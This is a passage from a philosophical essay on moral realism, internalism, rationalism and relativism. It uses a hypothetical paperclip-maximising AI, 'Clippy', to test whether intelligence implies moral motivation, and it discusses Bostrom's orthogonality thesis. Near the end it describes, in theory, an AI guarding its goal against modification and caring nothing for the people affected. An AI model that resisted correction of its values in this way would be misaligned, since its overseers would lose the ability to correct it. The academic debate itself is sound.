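She also asked what people mean by saying that we simply *have to* do what is right. A man has to go along if strong men are pulling him. Someone with a bad cold has to stay in bed or she will get worse, and a nurse has to make her rounds because she has accepted the job. None of these meanings fits a moral requirement on someone who is free to refuse, fears no penalty and has not agreed to anything. Foot suspected that all that remained was a feeling instilled by strict moral teaching, which we can have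 without a matching belief, just as we can feel as if we are falling without believing that we are moving downwards.

The last suggestion is weaker than the rest of her case. Strict teaching explains why many people feel that they must not split an infinitive, but it also explains why they feel that seven eights must be fifty-six, so the origin of a feeling does not show whether it has any basis beyond the teaching. But her challenge does not depend on this suggestion. Anyone who thinks that morality, unlike etiquette, gives reasons to everyone still has to explain the difference.

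In Foot's terms, it can be wrong for Clippy to run the furnace all night even though Clippy doesn't care, just as the smoking-room rule applied to the resigning member. But Clippy's indifference may mean that it has no reason to turn the furnace off.

### Four claims about moral authority

In *A puzzle about the rational authority of morality*, the American philosopher David Brink (1992) listed four claims that each seem plausible but cannot all be true. Philosophers already mentioned reject different ones.

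| Claim | Who gives it up |
|---|---|
| Moral requirements apply to people whatever their aims or interests. | Harman |
| Moral requirements give people reasons for action. | Foot in 1972 |
| A person's reasons depend on her own aims or interests. | Kant |
| Acting for others has no necessary connection with one's own aims or interests. | Foot in the 1950s |

Foot appears twice because in 1972 she retracted a view from an earlier article. She had thought it necessary to show that virtue must benefit the virtuous person, which would give even a selfish man a reason to be just.

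Brink was a leading externalist, and Lenman, in *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, called his book *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989) the most significant recent defence of externalism. Brink argued for realism by comparing ethics with other subjects. In a passage quoted in *David Brink*, a selection from his writings, he observes that people start out as realists about the external world and the unobservable things in scientific theories, and give this up only if philosophical objections persuade them. He thinks the same is true of ethics. We assume that some people see moral matters more clearly than others, and that opinion about slavery has improved. This puts the burden of proof on anti-realists, who have been willing to take it on.

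### Railton's knave

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) accepted that moral imperatives can apply to a rational agent who has no reason to obey them, as Foot's distinction allows.

Railton illustrated this with a character from Hume, the "sensible knave" who cheats or breaks his word whenever it suits him. Suppose that Knave accepts Hume's account of justice as a virtue directed at the general welfare. He can say that his attitude is unjust, and then ask, "But what is that to me?" Railton insists that Knave knows exactly what he is saying. Knave has no doubt that the general welfare exists, and his schemes depend on distinguishing officials who are just from those who only have a reputation for it. He regards religious ideas as fictions for weak minds, but he doesn't think this about justice. He does think that moralists have told myths about justice, such as that whoever sees what is just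 will automatically have a reason to do it. But people also tell myths about wealth, for instance that the rich are never happy, and Knave does not conclude that wealth doesn't exist.

A common reply to such cases is that the speaker only means "what other people call unjust". That reply is hard to apply to Railton's Knave, who would lose money if he could not distinguish real justice from its reputation. But the example is limited, because "just" describes conduct fairly specifically. It is harder to imagine Knave concluding that, all things considered, he *ought* not to cheat, and then asking why that should matter to him. Many of Railton's critics would say that Knave hadn't really reached that conclusion.

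Railton also answered the argument that moral judgements cannot be factual because two people with different ultimate values could disagree forever without either being irrational. If reason only serves one's ends, he says, the same is true of science. Forming beliefs is an activity, so what it is rational for someone to believe depends partly on what he wants. A person could then reject a scientific claim without being irrational, however strong the evidence, yet we do not infer that there are no scientific facts. Many philosophers would reject this view of reason, because they think that evidence can require a belief whether or not the belief is useful. If they are right, science has an authority over rational agents that morality, on Railton's own account, may lack.

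Railton still needed a positive reason to believe in facts about value. He said that a realist must show that they exist independently of our opinions and that they affect us, so that we can learn about them. He began with what is good for a person. Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller who craved milk, is compared with Tad, who has the same complaint but wants clear fluids and drinks them. Tad recovers and Lonnie stays listless. According to Railton, Tad now feels well because his wants fitted his interests better than Lonnie's did. Tad's belief that they fitted would not explain the difference, since Lonnie could have been just as confident about the milk.

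A sceptic can object that dehydration explains everything in Lonnie's case and the word "good" adds nothing. Railton can answer that the two explanations are compatible, because on his account Lonnie's good consists in such facts. The better-informed Lonnie wants him to drink water because of facts about his body, tastes and circumstances, and it is those facts, rather than the wanting, that make water good for him. This differs slightly from the view on Arbital, which identifies rightness with what our own way of deciding would arrive at under better conditions.

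### How "good" comes to refer to something

Richard Boyd gave the fullest externalist account of moral language in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), where he proposed treating "good" much as other philosophers had treated scientific words like "water". People talked about water for thousands of years without knowing that it was H2O, and many of their beliefs about it were false. But they were still talking about water, because the stuff in the rivers kept affecting how they used the word.

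Boyd's theory of reference, *causal regulation*, holds roughly that a word refers to a property if causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. These processes may include recognising easy cases, handing down roughly true beliefs, and deferring to people who know more. The tendency need not be strong, and people can still make large mistakes.

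Many useful words refer to something more complicated than H2O. Being healthy, for example, involves many bodily features that usually occur together, either because some help to sustain others or because an underlying process maintains them all. We have to find out which features these are through medical research, not by thinking about the word "healthy", and the answer is sometimes surprising. Some people have only some of the features, and no further discovery would show whether they are "really" healthy. Boyd calls such a group of properties a homeostatic cluster, and he thinks biological species are clusters too.

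He proposes that moral goodness is a cluster of this sort. It is made up of things that satisfy important human needs, probably including:

- love and friendship
- working with other people
- control over one's own life
- art and intellectual activity
- physical recreation

When people have these goods in moderation, each tends to support the others. Mutual respect, democracy and access to education help keep them together. An act or policy is good to the extent that it promotes these goods or strengthens whatever holds them together. We learn what belongs in the cluster partly from history. Boyd thinks, for instance, that people could not see just how morally peculiar slavery was until the first limited democracies gave them something to compare it with.

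This lets him explain how people with terrible moral theories can still be talking about morality. Most people have probably believed that God's will is the basis of right and wrong, a serious error if Boyd is right. But nearly all biologists before Darwin thought that God had designed each organism, and they still learned a great deal about anatomy. A harder case is the divine right of kings, which served the interests of kings and nobles rather than human well-being. Boyd replies that the doctrine was useful to kings only because talk of rights usually had something to do with people's real needs, and that this ordinary use gave the doctrine its appeal.

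Boyd's theory requires that the human goods do in fact support each other. If friendship generally undermined freedom, and art undermined both, there would be no single cluster for "good" to refer to. Boyd admits that he is relying on optimistic claims about human beings, and says he aims to show that realism is plausible, not that it is true. Yudkowsky took a comparable risk when he assumed that our values would reach a stable result on reflection, but Boyd's assumption is easier to test because it is about which goods support each other.

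Geirsson (2003), in *Moral Twin Earth*, objected to Boyd's semantics on the grounds that the properties regulating our use of a word may be superficial. If explorers found reptiles that looked exactly like tigers, both animals would have the look that regulates our use of "tiger", so Boyd would have to call the reptiles tigers. If a counterfeit had been everywhere that gold is now, he would have to call it gold. The gold case seems answerable, because the substance that has regulated *our* word is the one we actually dig up. In the tiger case, Boyd counts expert correction among the regulating processes, and zoologists would presumably correct us once they had dissected one of the reptiles.

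Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's *Good on Twin Earth* raises a more awkward problem. We defer to chemists about what water is, but not to scientists about what is good. Our views about goodness or justice change because our moral theory changes, and scientific findings matter only where moral theory gives them a place. He therefore suggests that moral words refer to kinds that matter normatively, not to kinds that matter in causal explanations. Boyd could reply that moral theory is an empirical study of human welfare. But someone might accept everything psychologists say about human needs and still ask whether we should meet them equally, and it is not obvious what experiment would settle the question.

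### An outsider at the village council

Boyd thought it obvious that there could be nonhuman thinkers who understood the facts about moral goodness but were "entirely indifferent to them in choosing how to act". He wrote this two decades before Yudkowsky's posts.

Suppose that Clippy starts attending the village council because the village owns the steel wire. It learns the word "good" there as a child or a foreigner might. It accepts correction, asks the nurse about illness, and learns to debate well. It argues that it would be good to move the oldest residents to drier houses inland. Maria says that it would be bad, because losing their friends would make them lonely, which would harm them more than the damp. Clippy has underestimated loneliness. On Boyd's account, it held a false belief about what is good, and Maria, who disagreed, was right. Clippy can change its mind after looking at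 the evidence, even though it never cared about the residents and will leave as soon as it has the wire.

The fixed-subject view allows all this too. The two theories differ about why Clippy, Maria and everyone else at the meeting have a common subject. Yudkowsky thinks Maria and her neighbours share one because their values would be close enough if they thought them through. Boyd thinks they share one because the same human goods have guided their use of the word, even though their private values could be quite different.

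The difference is clearest with a human outsider. Suppose a woman who grew up in Maria's village, and learned "wrong" from the people there, has always enjoyed hurting people and would still enjoy it after any amount of reflection. If her own idealised values fix what she means, she and Maria may be talking past each other when they argue about cruelty. On Boyd's theory they are talking about the same thing, and the woman is mistaken if she says that cruelty is fine. This fits how we ordinarily treat such people. Another advantage is that Bob and Sally no longer need similar psychologies to really disagree about abortion.

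The drawback is that the theory ties the subject of moral talk to a shared practice. If the aliens had their own practice, guided by different facts, as the pebble-sorters do, their word would presumably refer to something else. It is then unclear whether the human and the alien could disagree at all, a problem philosophers call Moral Twin Earth.

Boyd also thinks indifference usually makes people worse at moral judgement. We find out how others are doing largely through sympathy, by imagining ourselves in their position, and sympathy also makes us want to help. A person without it lacks both a motive and a source of information, and might not notice that a neighbour is ashamed to ask for food. This gives externalists a good explanation of why we feel that an indifferent person is missing something. The explanation does not apply to every mind, because Boyd says a nonhuman thinker could use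 a powerful theory of human psychology instead of sympathy, and some con artists may already do so.

### If moral facts are not natural facts

Boyd, Railton and Brink are *naturalists*, which means they take moral facts to be part of the world that science and ordinary observation investigate. Non-naturalists such as G. E. Moore think goodness is a further property that nobody can define in natural terms. A non-naturalist can accept externalism too. She would say it is simply true that the furnace ought to be turned off at midnight, and that Clippy can know this and still leave it on.

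She then has to explain how Clippy's word "ought" comes to be about that property. McPherson notes that Moore said little about how our words and thoughts come to be about the facts he believed in. She can't use Boyd's answer if non-natural properties don't cause anything, as most non-naturalists suppose. Railton, a naturalist, makes the same complaint when he says that causal contact with moral facts would be "intolerably odd" if they were a wholly separate kind of fact.

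She could fill the gap in two obvious ways. She could say that any sufficiently intelligent mind can grasp moral truths directly, as it can grasp that seven is prime. Clippy would then have the same subject as Maria even if it had never met a human being, a result Boyd cannot get. But she would need to explain why minds built for other purposes should have this ability. Or she could say that "ought" refers to the property it does because of the word's role in deciding how to act. This threatens her externalism, because Clippy does not use the word to decide anything and so could have the concept only by borrowing it from us.

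### Conscripts and volunteers

The most persistent complaint about externalist realism is that its moral facts have no authority. Knave can agree that he is being unjust and carry on. Copp (1991), in *Moral realism*, a critical notice of Brink's book, argued that Brink's theory cannot explain why moral judgements are normative, that is, why they concern what anyone is *to do*. Copp also thought that the theory could not deal properly with a nihilist who denies that there are any moral requirements. For example, a nihilist could accept every fact about health, friendship and democracy that Boyd might mention. Boyd would tell him that he has already admitted that some things are good, and the nihilist would reply that he has admitted only that people need them.

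Railton knew that his realism might seem not to take morality seriously enough. He replied that we have much the same grounds for accepting moral standards as for accepting standards of good evidence, since applying them helps us achieve lasting aims that most of us have. That may be all the justification our concern with morality needs, and it will satisfy people who have those aims.

Foot answered a version of the complaint before externalist realism existed. Kant had said that a truly moral person acts from respect for the moral law, and a person who follows morality only because of what he wants may look like a fraud. Foot thought Kant was misled by his belief that we do everything for our own pleasure except what we do from duty. A charitable man can simply want other people's good, and a man can be just because he loves truth and liberty and wants everybody to receive a minimum of respect.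 Such wants are not ulterior motives, and they can last through great hardship. *Externalism, motivation, and moral knowledge* (2011) makes a related point on behalf of later externalists, arguing that a virtuous person can care directly about justice and not only about doing whatever turns out to be right.

Foot agreed that we can correctly say that someone who has never cared about morality morally ought to care. She denied that this gives him a reason to start, and said that people who try to settle the matter by stressing the word "ought" are trying to give it a "magic force". She thought this alarms us because we imagine that only the authority of morality prevents everyone from giving it up. During the siege of Leningrad, she said, only the loyalty of their fellow citizens stood between the people and the German army, and it did not trouble them that those citizens might not have been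 loyal. She suggested that we think of ourselves as volunteers who have joined together to fight for liberty and justice.

That is a good answer to the fear that people will desert, but it does not answer the Kantian's objection. *Mrs. Foot on the Sufficiency of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1971), a reply to an earlier version of her paper, stressed that for Kant the force of a moral consideration does not depend on what a person happens to desire. A Kantian can admire the defenders of Leningrad and still say that a citizen who sold the city's bread to the enemy had a reason not to, whatever he felt about his neighbours. Foot has to say that he was a villain but may have had no such reason. Many people find this hard to accept when they think about the victims, though it is easier to accept about Clippy, since Clippy was never one of the citizens.

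In the end Foot didn't accept it either. According to Women in Parenthesis' *Philippa Foot Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives article for teachers* (2021), she later rejected the comparison with etiquette and came to see morality as a feature of the kind of creatures we are. In her book *Natural Goodness* (2001) she compared a person without justice to a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt. Just as the wolf is defective as a wolf, the person is defective as a human being, including in how he reasons about what to do. Foot could now say that the man who sold the bread had a reason not to, even if he cared for nobody. But her argument appeals to how human beings live, so it doesn't extend to Clippy. Clippy could at most be defective as a paperclip maximiser, if it made too few paperclips.

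## Rationalism: moral truths that any fully rational agent would act on

Foot's later argument does not apply to Clippy, and rationalists want one that does. They hold that if an act is wrong, every rational agent has a reason not to do it, and that a fully rational agent would act on that reason. Most of them can grant that Clippy might exist, and even that it might know which acts are wrong. But they say it would still fail to meet a standard that applies to it whatever it wants, much as a man who contradicts himself makes a mistake even if he doesn't mind.

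Rationalists therefore need the thick notion of rationality. It helps to begin with an end that has nothing to do with morality.

### Pain on a future Tuesday

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a hedonist who cares about the quality of all his future experiences, except those that will happen on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. But if he has to choose in advance between an agonising operation on Tuesday and a much milder one on Wednesday, he chooses Tuesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the person it will hurt, and that "Tuesday" is just a name on a conventional calendar, but he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays.

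If rationality is only skill in choosing means, the man is not irrational, because he has chosen efficiently given what he cares about. Parfit thought he was plainly irrational, and concluded that rationality must involve more than choosing means well. This is probably the best argument for the thick notion. It doesn't rely on any moral claims, since the man harms only himself.

A comparison with belief strengthens the argument. Suppose another man expects bread to poison him next Tuesday, although it never has before. If his starting assumptions are odd enough, this expectation is consistent with all his past meals. We would still call him irrational, so we already require more of beliefs than consistency. The rationalist asks why we should not require more of ends too. Humeans answer that beliefs are supposed to match the world and desires are not. That is a real difference, but it doesn't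 explain why the hedonist's pattern of concern seems so defective.

Sharon Street defended the hedonist in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, where she distinguished two ways of understanding him. On the first, which Chappell discusses in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), the man's preferences change at midnight and he regrets the operation he booked. Street pointed out that his earlier and later selves are then effectively in conflict, and Chappell agrees that this complicates the case. It also weakens the argument, because we may be reacting to the predictable regret, and even a fairly thin theory of rationality could include a rule against plans that one knows one will regret. If instead he doesn't mind the pain even when Tuesday comes, his choice looks much less mad, but he no longer quite fits Parfit's description.

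Even if Parfit is right about the hedonist, rationalists about morality still have to show that Clippy is irrational. Clippy neglects other people's pain rather than its own, so to accuse it of the hedonist's mistake, they would have to show that whose pain it is matters as little as which day it falls on. Parfit argued in that direction, since he thought that personal identity matters much less than we suppose. But many people who find the hedonist absurd also think it sensible to care more about their own future than about a stranger's.

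### What everyone would want

In the comments on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Chappell replied to Yudkowsky that standards common to all fully reasonable agents are essential to the concept of morality, so it is no accident that Bob and Sally each expect to be able to persuade the other. Even if only brain surgery could change Bob's mind, Chappell would still call him mistaken, because he thinks that depends on what fully reasonable agents would accept.

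If Chappell is right, Bob and Sally can be talking about the same thing when they discuss morality, even if their own values would never converge. The same is true of Clippy, if it has moral beliefs at all. But we need to know what makes an agent fully reasonable, and Chappell doubted that any procedure describable in empirical terms could guarantee that people would end up affirming the right standards.

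Smith needed an answer in *The Moral Problem*, because he analysed rightness as what we would all want done if we were fully rational. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, sets out what Smith required of a fully rational agent, most of which came from the English philosopher Bernard Williams:

- She has no false beliefs, and she has all the relevant true ones.
- She deliberates correctly, which includes finding good means to her ends and properly imagining her options.
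- Depression, apathy and similar conditions are not distorting her judgement.
- She wants her desires as a whole to be coherent and justified.

Nothing on this list mentions other people's welfare. If Smith had included concern for others in the definition, agreement among fully rational agents would have followed from the definition alone, and we would have learned nothing from it.

Smith also had to say what it would be for desires to converge. One person may like beer and another wine, however much they reflect, and that difference looks harmless. Smith treated such preferences as part of a person's circumstances. A beer drinker can agree that he would have a reason to go to a good wine bar if he preferred wine. Sobel thinks this handles tastes well, but he points out that it doesn't work for ideals, and he uses an example from Allan Gibbard to show the difference. Gibbard dislikes spinach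 but is willing to eat it if he ever comes to like it. He also opposes cruelty, and he wants never to be cruel, even if he someday comes to want to be. Smith's convergence would therefore require all fully rational agents to share every ideal, including personal ones that nobody regards as moral, such as always dressing fashionably.

Clippy's aim is like one of Gibbard's ideals. Clippy wants paperclips to exist even in a future where it has stopped wanting them, so it cannot treat paperclips as a matter of taste, as we treat beer and wine.

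Smith had a conceptual argument for requiring convergence. Without it, he said, my reasons would depend on whatever desires I happened to start with, which would be arbitrary, and an arbitrary fact doesn't justify anything. Sobel replies that his liking for chocolate ice cream is arbitrary in this sense but still gives him a good reason to choose chocolate. Worse, if reasons required convergence, the existence of fully rational agents who wanted something else would leave him with no reason to avoid pain. Smith now accepts part of this objection. He thinks he was wrong to insist that our non-moral reasons must not be arbitrary, because people need some room to decide how they want to live.

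### Would the desires of rational agents converge?

Hallvard Lillehammer notes that the process of becoming fully rational, as Smith describes it, is the same for everyone and includes learning all the relevant facts. If two agents went through this process and still wanted different things, the obvious explanation would be that they started with different desires. The question is whether reasoning can remove such differences.

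Smith was optimistic that rational people would eventually agree about morality, and *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* quotes his three reasons. First, we tend to overlook how much people already agree about. Second, moral argument helped to resolve past disagreements that seemed just as entrenched as today's. Third, when a current dispute looks hopeless, we can often explain why in a way that doesn't count against eventual agreement among rational people.

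The historical evidence is weaker than it looks. Sobel observes that many past agreements came about through force, religious authority or factual mistakes, and that people often argued with others who already shared their upbringing and moral vocabulary. Persuading such people is little evidence that the same argument would persuade someone who started from quite different values. The agreements would support Smith only if people from radically different cultures had reached them for good reasons. Even then, they would be evidence only about human beings. Smith's analysis covers every possible fully rational agent, so, as Sobel says, we could not make ourselves right by killing the people who disagreed.

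Because Smith requires unanimity, even one exception is a problem for his view. Harman proposed a successful criminal who robs strangers without regret and seems to make no reasoning error. Smith had suggested that such holdouts are intellectually arrogant, but *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that his response to Harman is inadequate.

Smith has since described a problem he couldn't solve. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, named after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully and finds grounds to reject them. Shinger ends up wanting what a utilitarian wants, and Shcanlon ends up wanting what fits principles that people could reasonably agree on. Smith can't tell whether either has reasoned badly by checking who wants what is really desirable, because he had defined the desirable as what ideal reasoners want and would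 first have to know who reasons ideally. He therefore now thinks the book's approach leads to a dead end. He also concedes that readers who accept his analysis but not his optimism have some grounds for becoming error theorists.

### Reasons that start from what an agent already wants

Williams would not have expected convergence. In *Internal and External Reasons*, he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if she could come to be motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from the motivations she already has. Her reasons can therefore differ from her current wishes. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin has no reason to drink what he mixes from it, because he would lose the desire to drink it if he knew what it was. Williams counted loyalties, projects and habits of emotional response as motivations, as well as desires.

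Williams argued that a reason for someone to act must be one he could act on, so that it could help explain what he does. Suppose a husband treats his wife badly, and no amount of clear thinking, starting from his existing motives, would make him care. Williams allowed that we can call him selfish, brutal and many other things. But he thought that if we also say the man has a reason to be kinder, we are either saying something false or only saying that we wish he were different. This is close to Foot's view in 1972.

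Christine Korsgaard, a Harvard philosopher in the tradition of Kant, found a gap in this argument. Williams had shown at most that a reason must be able to move people insofar as they are rational. It doesn't follow that reasons depend on motives that vary from person to person. If some principles move all rational agents just because they are rational, then everyone can reach those principles by deliberating. Williams's conclusion follows only if there are no such principles, so his argument can't rule them out.

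Smith tried to supply one by adding to Williams's account of deliberation a requirement that agents make their desires into a system. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, objects that rational deliberation does not require this. A woman might love her garden, a football club and three of her five cousins without any principle connecting them, and it is hard to see what mistake she is making.

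Street's ideally coherent Caligula, an example she takes from Gibbard, would meet the requirement as easily as Clippy does. He wants other people to suffer as much as possible, and he has no false beliefs, conflicting aims or hidden sympathy. The historical emperor was presumably confused in many ways, and better information or a calmer mind might have improved him. Street accepts that the ideal version has no reason to stop, though we would have excellent reasons to lock him up. She thinks this sounds outrageous mainly because we picture a human being, who would almost certainly have some concern that cruelty frustrates. A real case, in her view, would be more like a visitor from another planet.

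Caligula is a nearly decisive counterexample to the view that morality can be derived from coherence and information alone. He is much less of a problem for Parfit, who would say that the pain of Caligula's victims gives him a reason to stop whether or not he could reason his way to it. Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, also rejects the assumption that what we have reason to do is what we would want to do if we were fully rational. But Parfit's answer implies that a man could make no errors in logic or planning and still never see the most important reasons he has. Rationalists who find this unacceptable have looked for something in agency itself that would commit Caligula to caring about his victims.

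### What agents commit themselves to by acting

Korsgaard's argument in *The Sources of Normativity* starts from a difference between people and other animals. As she describes it, an animal simply acts on its desires, but a person can notice a desire, step back from it and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. From there the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Once we can ask this question, we need some principle that tells us which of our desires to treat as reasons.
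2. We have to adopt the principle ourselves. If someone else imposed it, we could ask whether to follow it, and we would be back where we started.
3. What guides our choice of principle is how we think of ourselves. A psychiatrist who values being one will not gossip about her patients. Korsgaard calls this a practical identity.
4. We need practical identities only because we are reflective beings who cannot act without reasons. So anyone who values a particular identity must also value her own humanity, which is the source of her reasons.
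5. Reasons are not private, so we must value humanity in other people too.

Korsgaard acknowledges that the early steps do not lead to morality. The principle someone adopts might cover only the desire of the moment, or only her own life, in which case she would be an egoist. The philosopher G. A. Cohen pressed this point with the example of a Mafioso who thinks of himself as a man of honour and would despise himself if he failed to kill when honour required it. Korsgaard's reply, which depends on the last two steps, is that his obligation is real in a way, but that if he kept reflecting he would find a deeper obligation to give up the role.

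The fourth step appears in a passage that Philosophy News quotes from the book. She argues that you cannot act without reasons and that your humanity is their source, so you must value your humanity if you are to act at all. A sceptic can reply that we rely on many things without valuing them for their own sake. A burglar needs good hearing for his work, but he need not think hearing is valuable in itself or think it bad if his victims are deaf.

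To support the fifth step, Korsgaard points out that if you are tormenting a stranger and he calls out to you to stop, you cannot hear his words as mere noise, because you hear that he is giving you a reason. This seems true of almost everyone. But the ideally coherent Caligula could understand the words perfectly and take them as a sign that his torment was succeeding.

Korsgaard's argument may not apply to Clippy at all. On Yudkowsky's account, Clippy doesn't ask whether its decisions are justified. If it rewrites its own program, it chooses the new version by working out how many paperclips will result. In this respect it resembles animals as Korsgaard describes them, although unlike them it can design factories. Korsgaard could say that morality binds only reflective agents and that Clippy isn't one. That would protect her theory, but it would also mean that Clippy violated no requirement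 of its own when it ran the furnace all night.

Smith has also turned to agency since giving up on his earlier argument. Some kinds of thing, he says, have a standard for being a good one. A good parasite, for example, succeeds in getting its nourishment from its host. An agent forms beliefs about how to get what it wants and acts on them, so a good agent has and reliably uses the abilities to do this. But its success is fragile if its desires tomorrow will undo its plans today, or if other agents get in its way. Smith concludes that, to make success more secure, an ideal agent must also want everyone to have the abilities that agents need, and want not to interfere with anybody's use of them. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) develops this into two moral principles that we have to weigh against each other, one resembling a principle of duty and the other a principle about good consequences.

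It is easy to see why an agent should want others not to interfere with it, but harder to see why it should want not to interfere with them. Smith answers that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, which makes each one's success more secure than if it depended on luck, isolation or superior strength. This shows that a community of considerate agents is good for its members. It is less clear that it shows what is wrong with an inconsiderate agent. If Clippy's neighbours leave it alone, their restraint protects Clippy, and Clippy's own restraint helps it only to the extent that it affects their behaviour.

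David Enoch raised a more general problem in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Suppose Korsgaard or Smith has shown that nobody can be an agent without being committed to morality. Enoch imagines someone who replies that she will be a *shmagent* instead. A shmagent is very like an agent and gets a great deal done, but lacks whatever aim the philosopher has found essential to agency. Enoch asks why she should care that she doesn't count as an agent. Similarly, even if playing chess involves trying to checkmate your opponent, that doesn't give anyone a reason to play.

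Defenders of the strategy reply that we can stop playing chess but cannot stop being agents, since anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already acting as one. Enoch answered that being unable to leave a game does not give you a reason to play it well. The defenders' reply has some force against human sceptics, who do ask for reasons and seem unable to stop. It is much weaker against Clippy, which doesn't ask for reasons. Clippy counts as an agent if agency requires very little, but then it is hard to see how morality follows from agency. Morality may follow if agency requires more, but in that case Clippy could be a shmagent and make just as many paperclips.

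### The orthogonality thesis

Whether a mind like Clippy could exist is a separate question. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) says it could, because how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. He calls this claim the *orthogonality thesis*, after a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where an agent could sit almost anywhere.

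Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He deliberately avoids the word "rationality", and his example is Parfit's hedonist, who doesn't care about pain he will suffer on future Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning to have his pain on Tuesdays. Similarly, Bostrom says that even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent could be a superb planner and lack the ability needed to understand them.

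The thesis fits with Hume's view that belief alone doesn't motivate anyone, but Bostrom doesn't rely on that view. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to outweigh them, or might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might also work so differently from us that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires.

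The orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, has exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that wants to be less intelligent probably won't stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally. He defends a restricted version that excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that keeping track of them would cripple the agent.

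Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, a mind that pursues paperclips is possible. In the strong form, such a mind need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything about itself, and pursuing the goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. The thesis doesn't imply that an agent could achieve impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

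His main argument develops the story about aliens who pay us for paperclips. To earn the money, we would do the necessary physics and remember to eat. We would need to know how many paperclips each plan would produce and how to find the plans that produce the most. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would need answers to the same questions, and they would be no harder to find without payment. A lack of natural curiosity would not hold it back either, because it could see as well as we can that science leads to more paperclips.

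Armstrong shows how much one has to accept to claim that no efficient agent could have a certain goal. A society that badly wanted to build an efficient agent with that goal would have to fail, even with a million years and enormous resources. The society could not achieve the goal by its own efforts either, since it would then be an efficient agent with that goal. Armstrong thinks this last claim contradicts everything we know about human nature, because people have worked hard for all sorts of things when threatened or paid.

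This story strongly supports the claim that pursuing paperclips requires no special kind of thinking. It supports somewhat less strongly the claim that an agent could go on wanting them, because the people in the story want the aliens' money for ordinary human uses. A critic can say that paperclips are sensible as a means, and that the problem arises only when a reflective mind treats them as the whole point of its existence. Yudkowsky accepts that the strong thesis would be false if a mind had special difficulty in making sure that it kept pursuing paperclips.

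Yudkowsky answers that Clippy would protect its goal for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the murder pill. Clippy judges a change to itself by the number of paperclips that would result, and there would be fewer if it came to care about people. He adds that mathematical models of agents that can rewrite themselves leave the choice of goal open, although the ones he describes would need impossible amounts of computing time. He also reports a doubt from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thought it a serious possibility that only some goals would stay stable in powerful AI systems of realistic size. Kindness might be among the unstable goals, so Christiano's doubt does not support the hope that intelligence leads to morality.

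### Would a clever enough mind give up paperclips?

Some critics do have that hope. Their argument has three steps:

1. Some ends are objectively worth pursuing, and making paperclips for their own sake is not one of them.
2. A mind that was good enough at reasoning in general would discover this.
3. Once it had discovered this, it would change its ends.

To support the second step, critics point out that a machine able to take over the world would have to know calculus and would surely know that there are no married bachelors, neither of which it would learn by observation. If it can discover abstract truths like these, they argue, it would be strange if it could not discover truths about value. We can imagine a mind that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, but we would not expect to meet one. They add that natural selection did not shape human beings to find moral truths,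 yet we can see that there is something wrong with Parfit's hedonist.

Someone who accepts the first step can still reject the second. People who go wrong in arithmetic eventually contradict themselves or run out of money, but Street's Caligula does neither. If reasoning can only make our views more coherent, then our conclusions depend on the views we started with, as they did for Shinger and Shcanlon. Followers of Parfit can say this and remain realists. In their view, an agent needs a sensible starting point as well as intelligence to recognise the right ends. Critics of orthogonality must therefore show that reasoning can give a mind new insight into what is worth wanting, even if the mind starts with nothing that points that way.

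Externalists and defenders of the fixed-subject view can accept the second step and reject the third. They expect that Clippy would answer ethical questions very well and then go back to making paperclips. Critics reply that people do overcome inherited inclinations by thinking about them, for instance when they decide that a custom disgusts them but harms nobody. That is true, but those people already cared about harm. Defenders of the third step have to show that the discovery would also move a mind with no such concern. That claim is universal internalism, and the human examples don't establish it.

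Defining "intelligent" to exclude anything with a pointless goal would not help, because the label would not change what Clippy does. Yudkowsky makes the same point about thick definitions of rationality. But this does not refute the three-step argument, whose supporters predict that a sufficiently capable Clippy would behave differently. They have to defend that prediction and explain, step by step, what would go wrong for a mind that kept its old goal.

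They also have to show that it would go wrong for every possible mind of that kind. The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds could exist, so it would not be refuted if a thousand very intelligent machines all turned out to be kind. Yudkowsky says the thesis doesn't imply that every design can have every goal, or that anyone would want to build a paperclip maximiser. Bostrom adds that it may be hard in practice to give a very intelligent machine the goal we want. So someone could accept the thesis and still think, on other grounds, that the machines people actually train are likely to share many of our concerns.

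Bostrom's thesis doesn't entail relativism either. Clippy isn't answering a question about what is justified when it chooses, so its choices cannot show that paperclips matter as much as the village. Parfit could accept the thesis and still say that Clippy was ignoring the best reasons. The thesis poses a greater threat to Smith's original theory. If Clippy could meet all of Smith's conditions for full rationality and still want only paperclips, fully rational agents would not converge, and by Smith's own analysis no act would be right for anyone, including Maria.

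## Relativism: agents with different goals speak about different things

Relativists can accept that the desires of rational agents would never converge. They hold that moral words are incomplete in the way that "large" is. A dog can be large for a chihuahua and small for a dog, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is large without a comparison. If "wrong" works like this, two people with different aims can both speak truly when one calls an act wrong and the other denies it.

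### Martians and a contract killer

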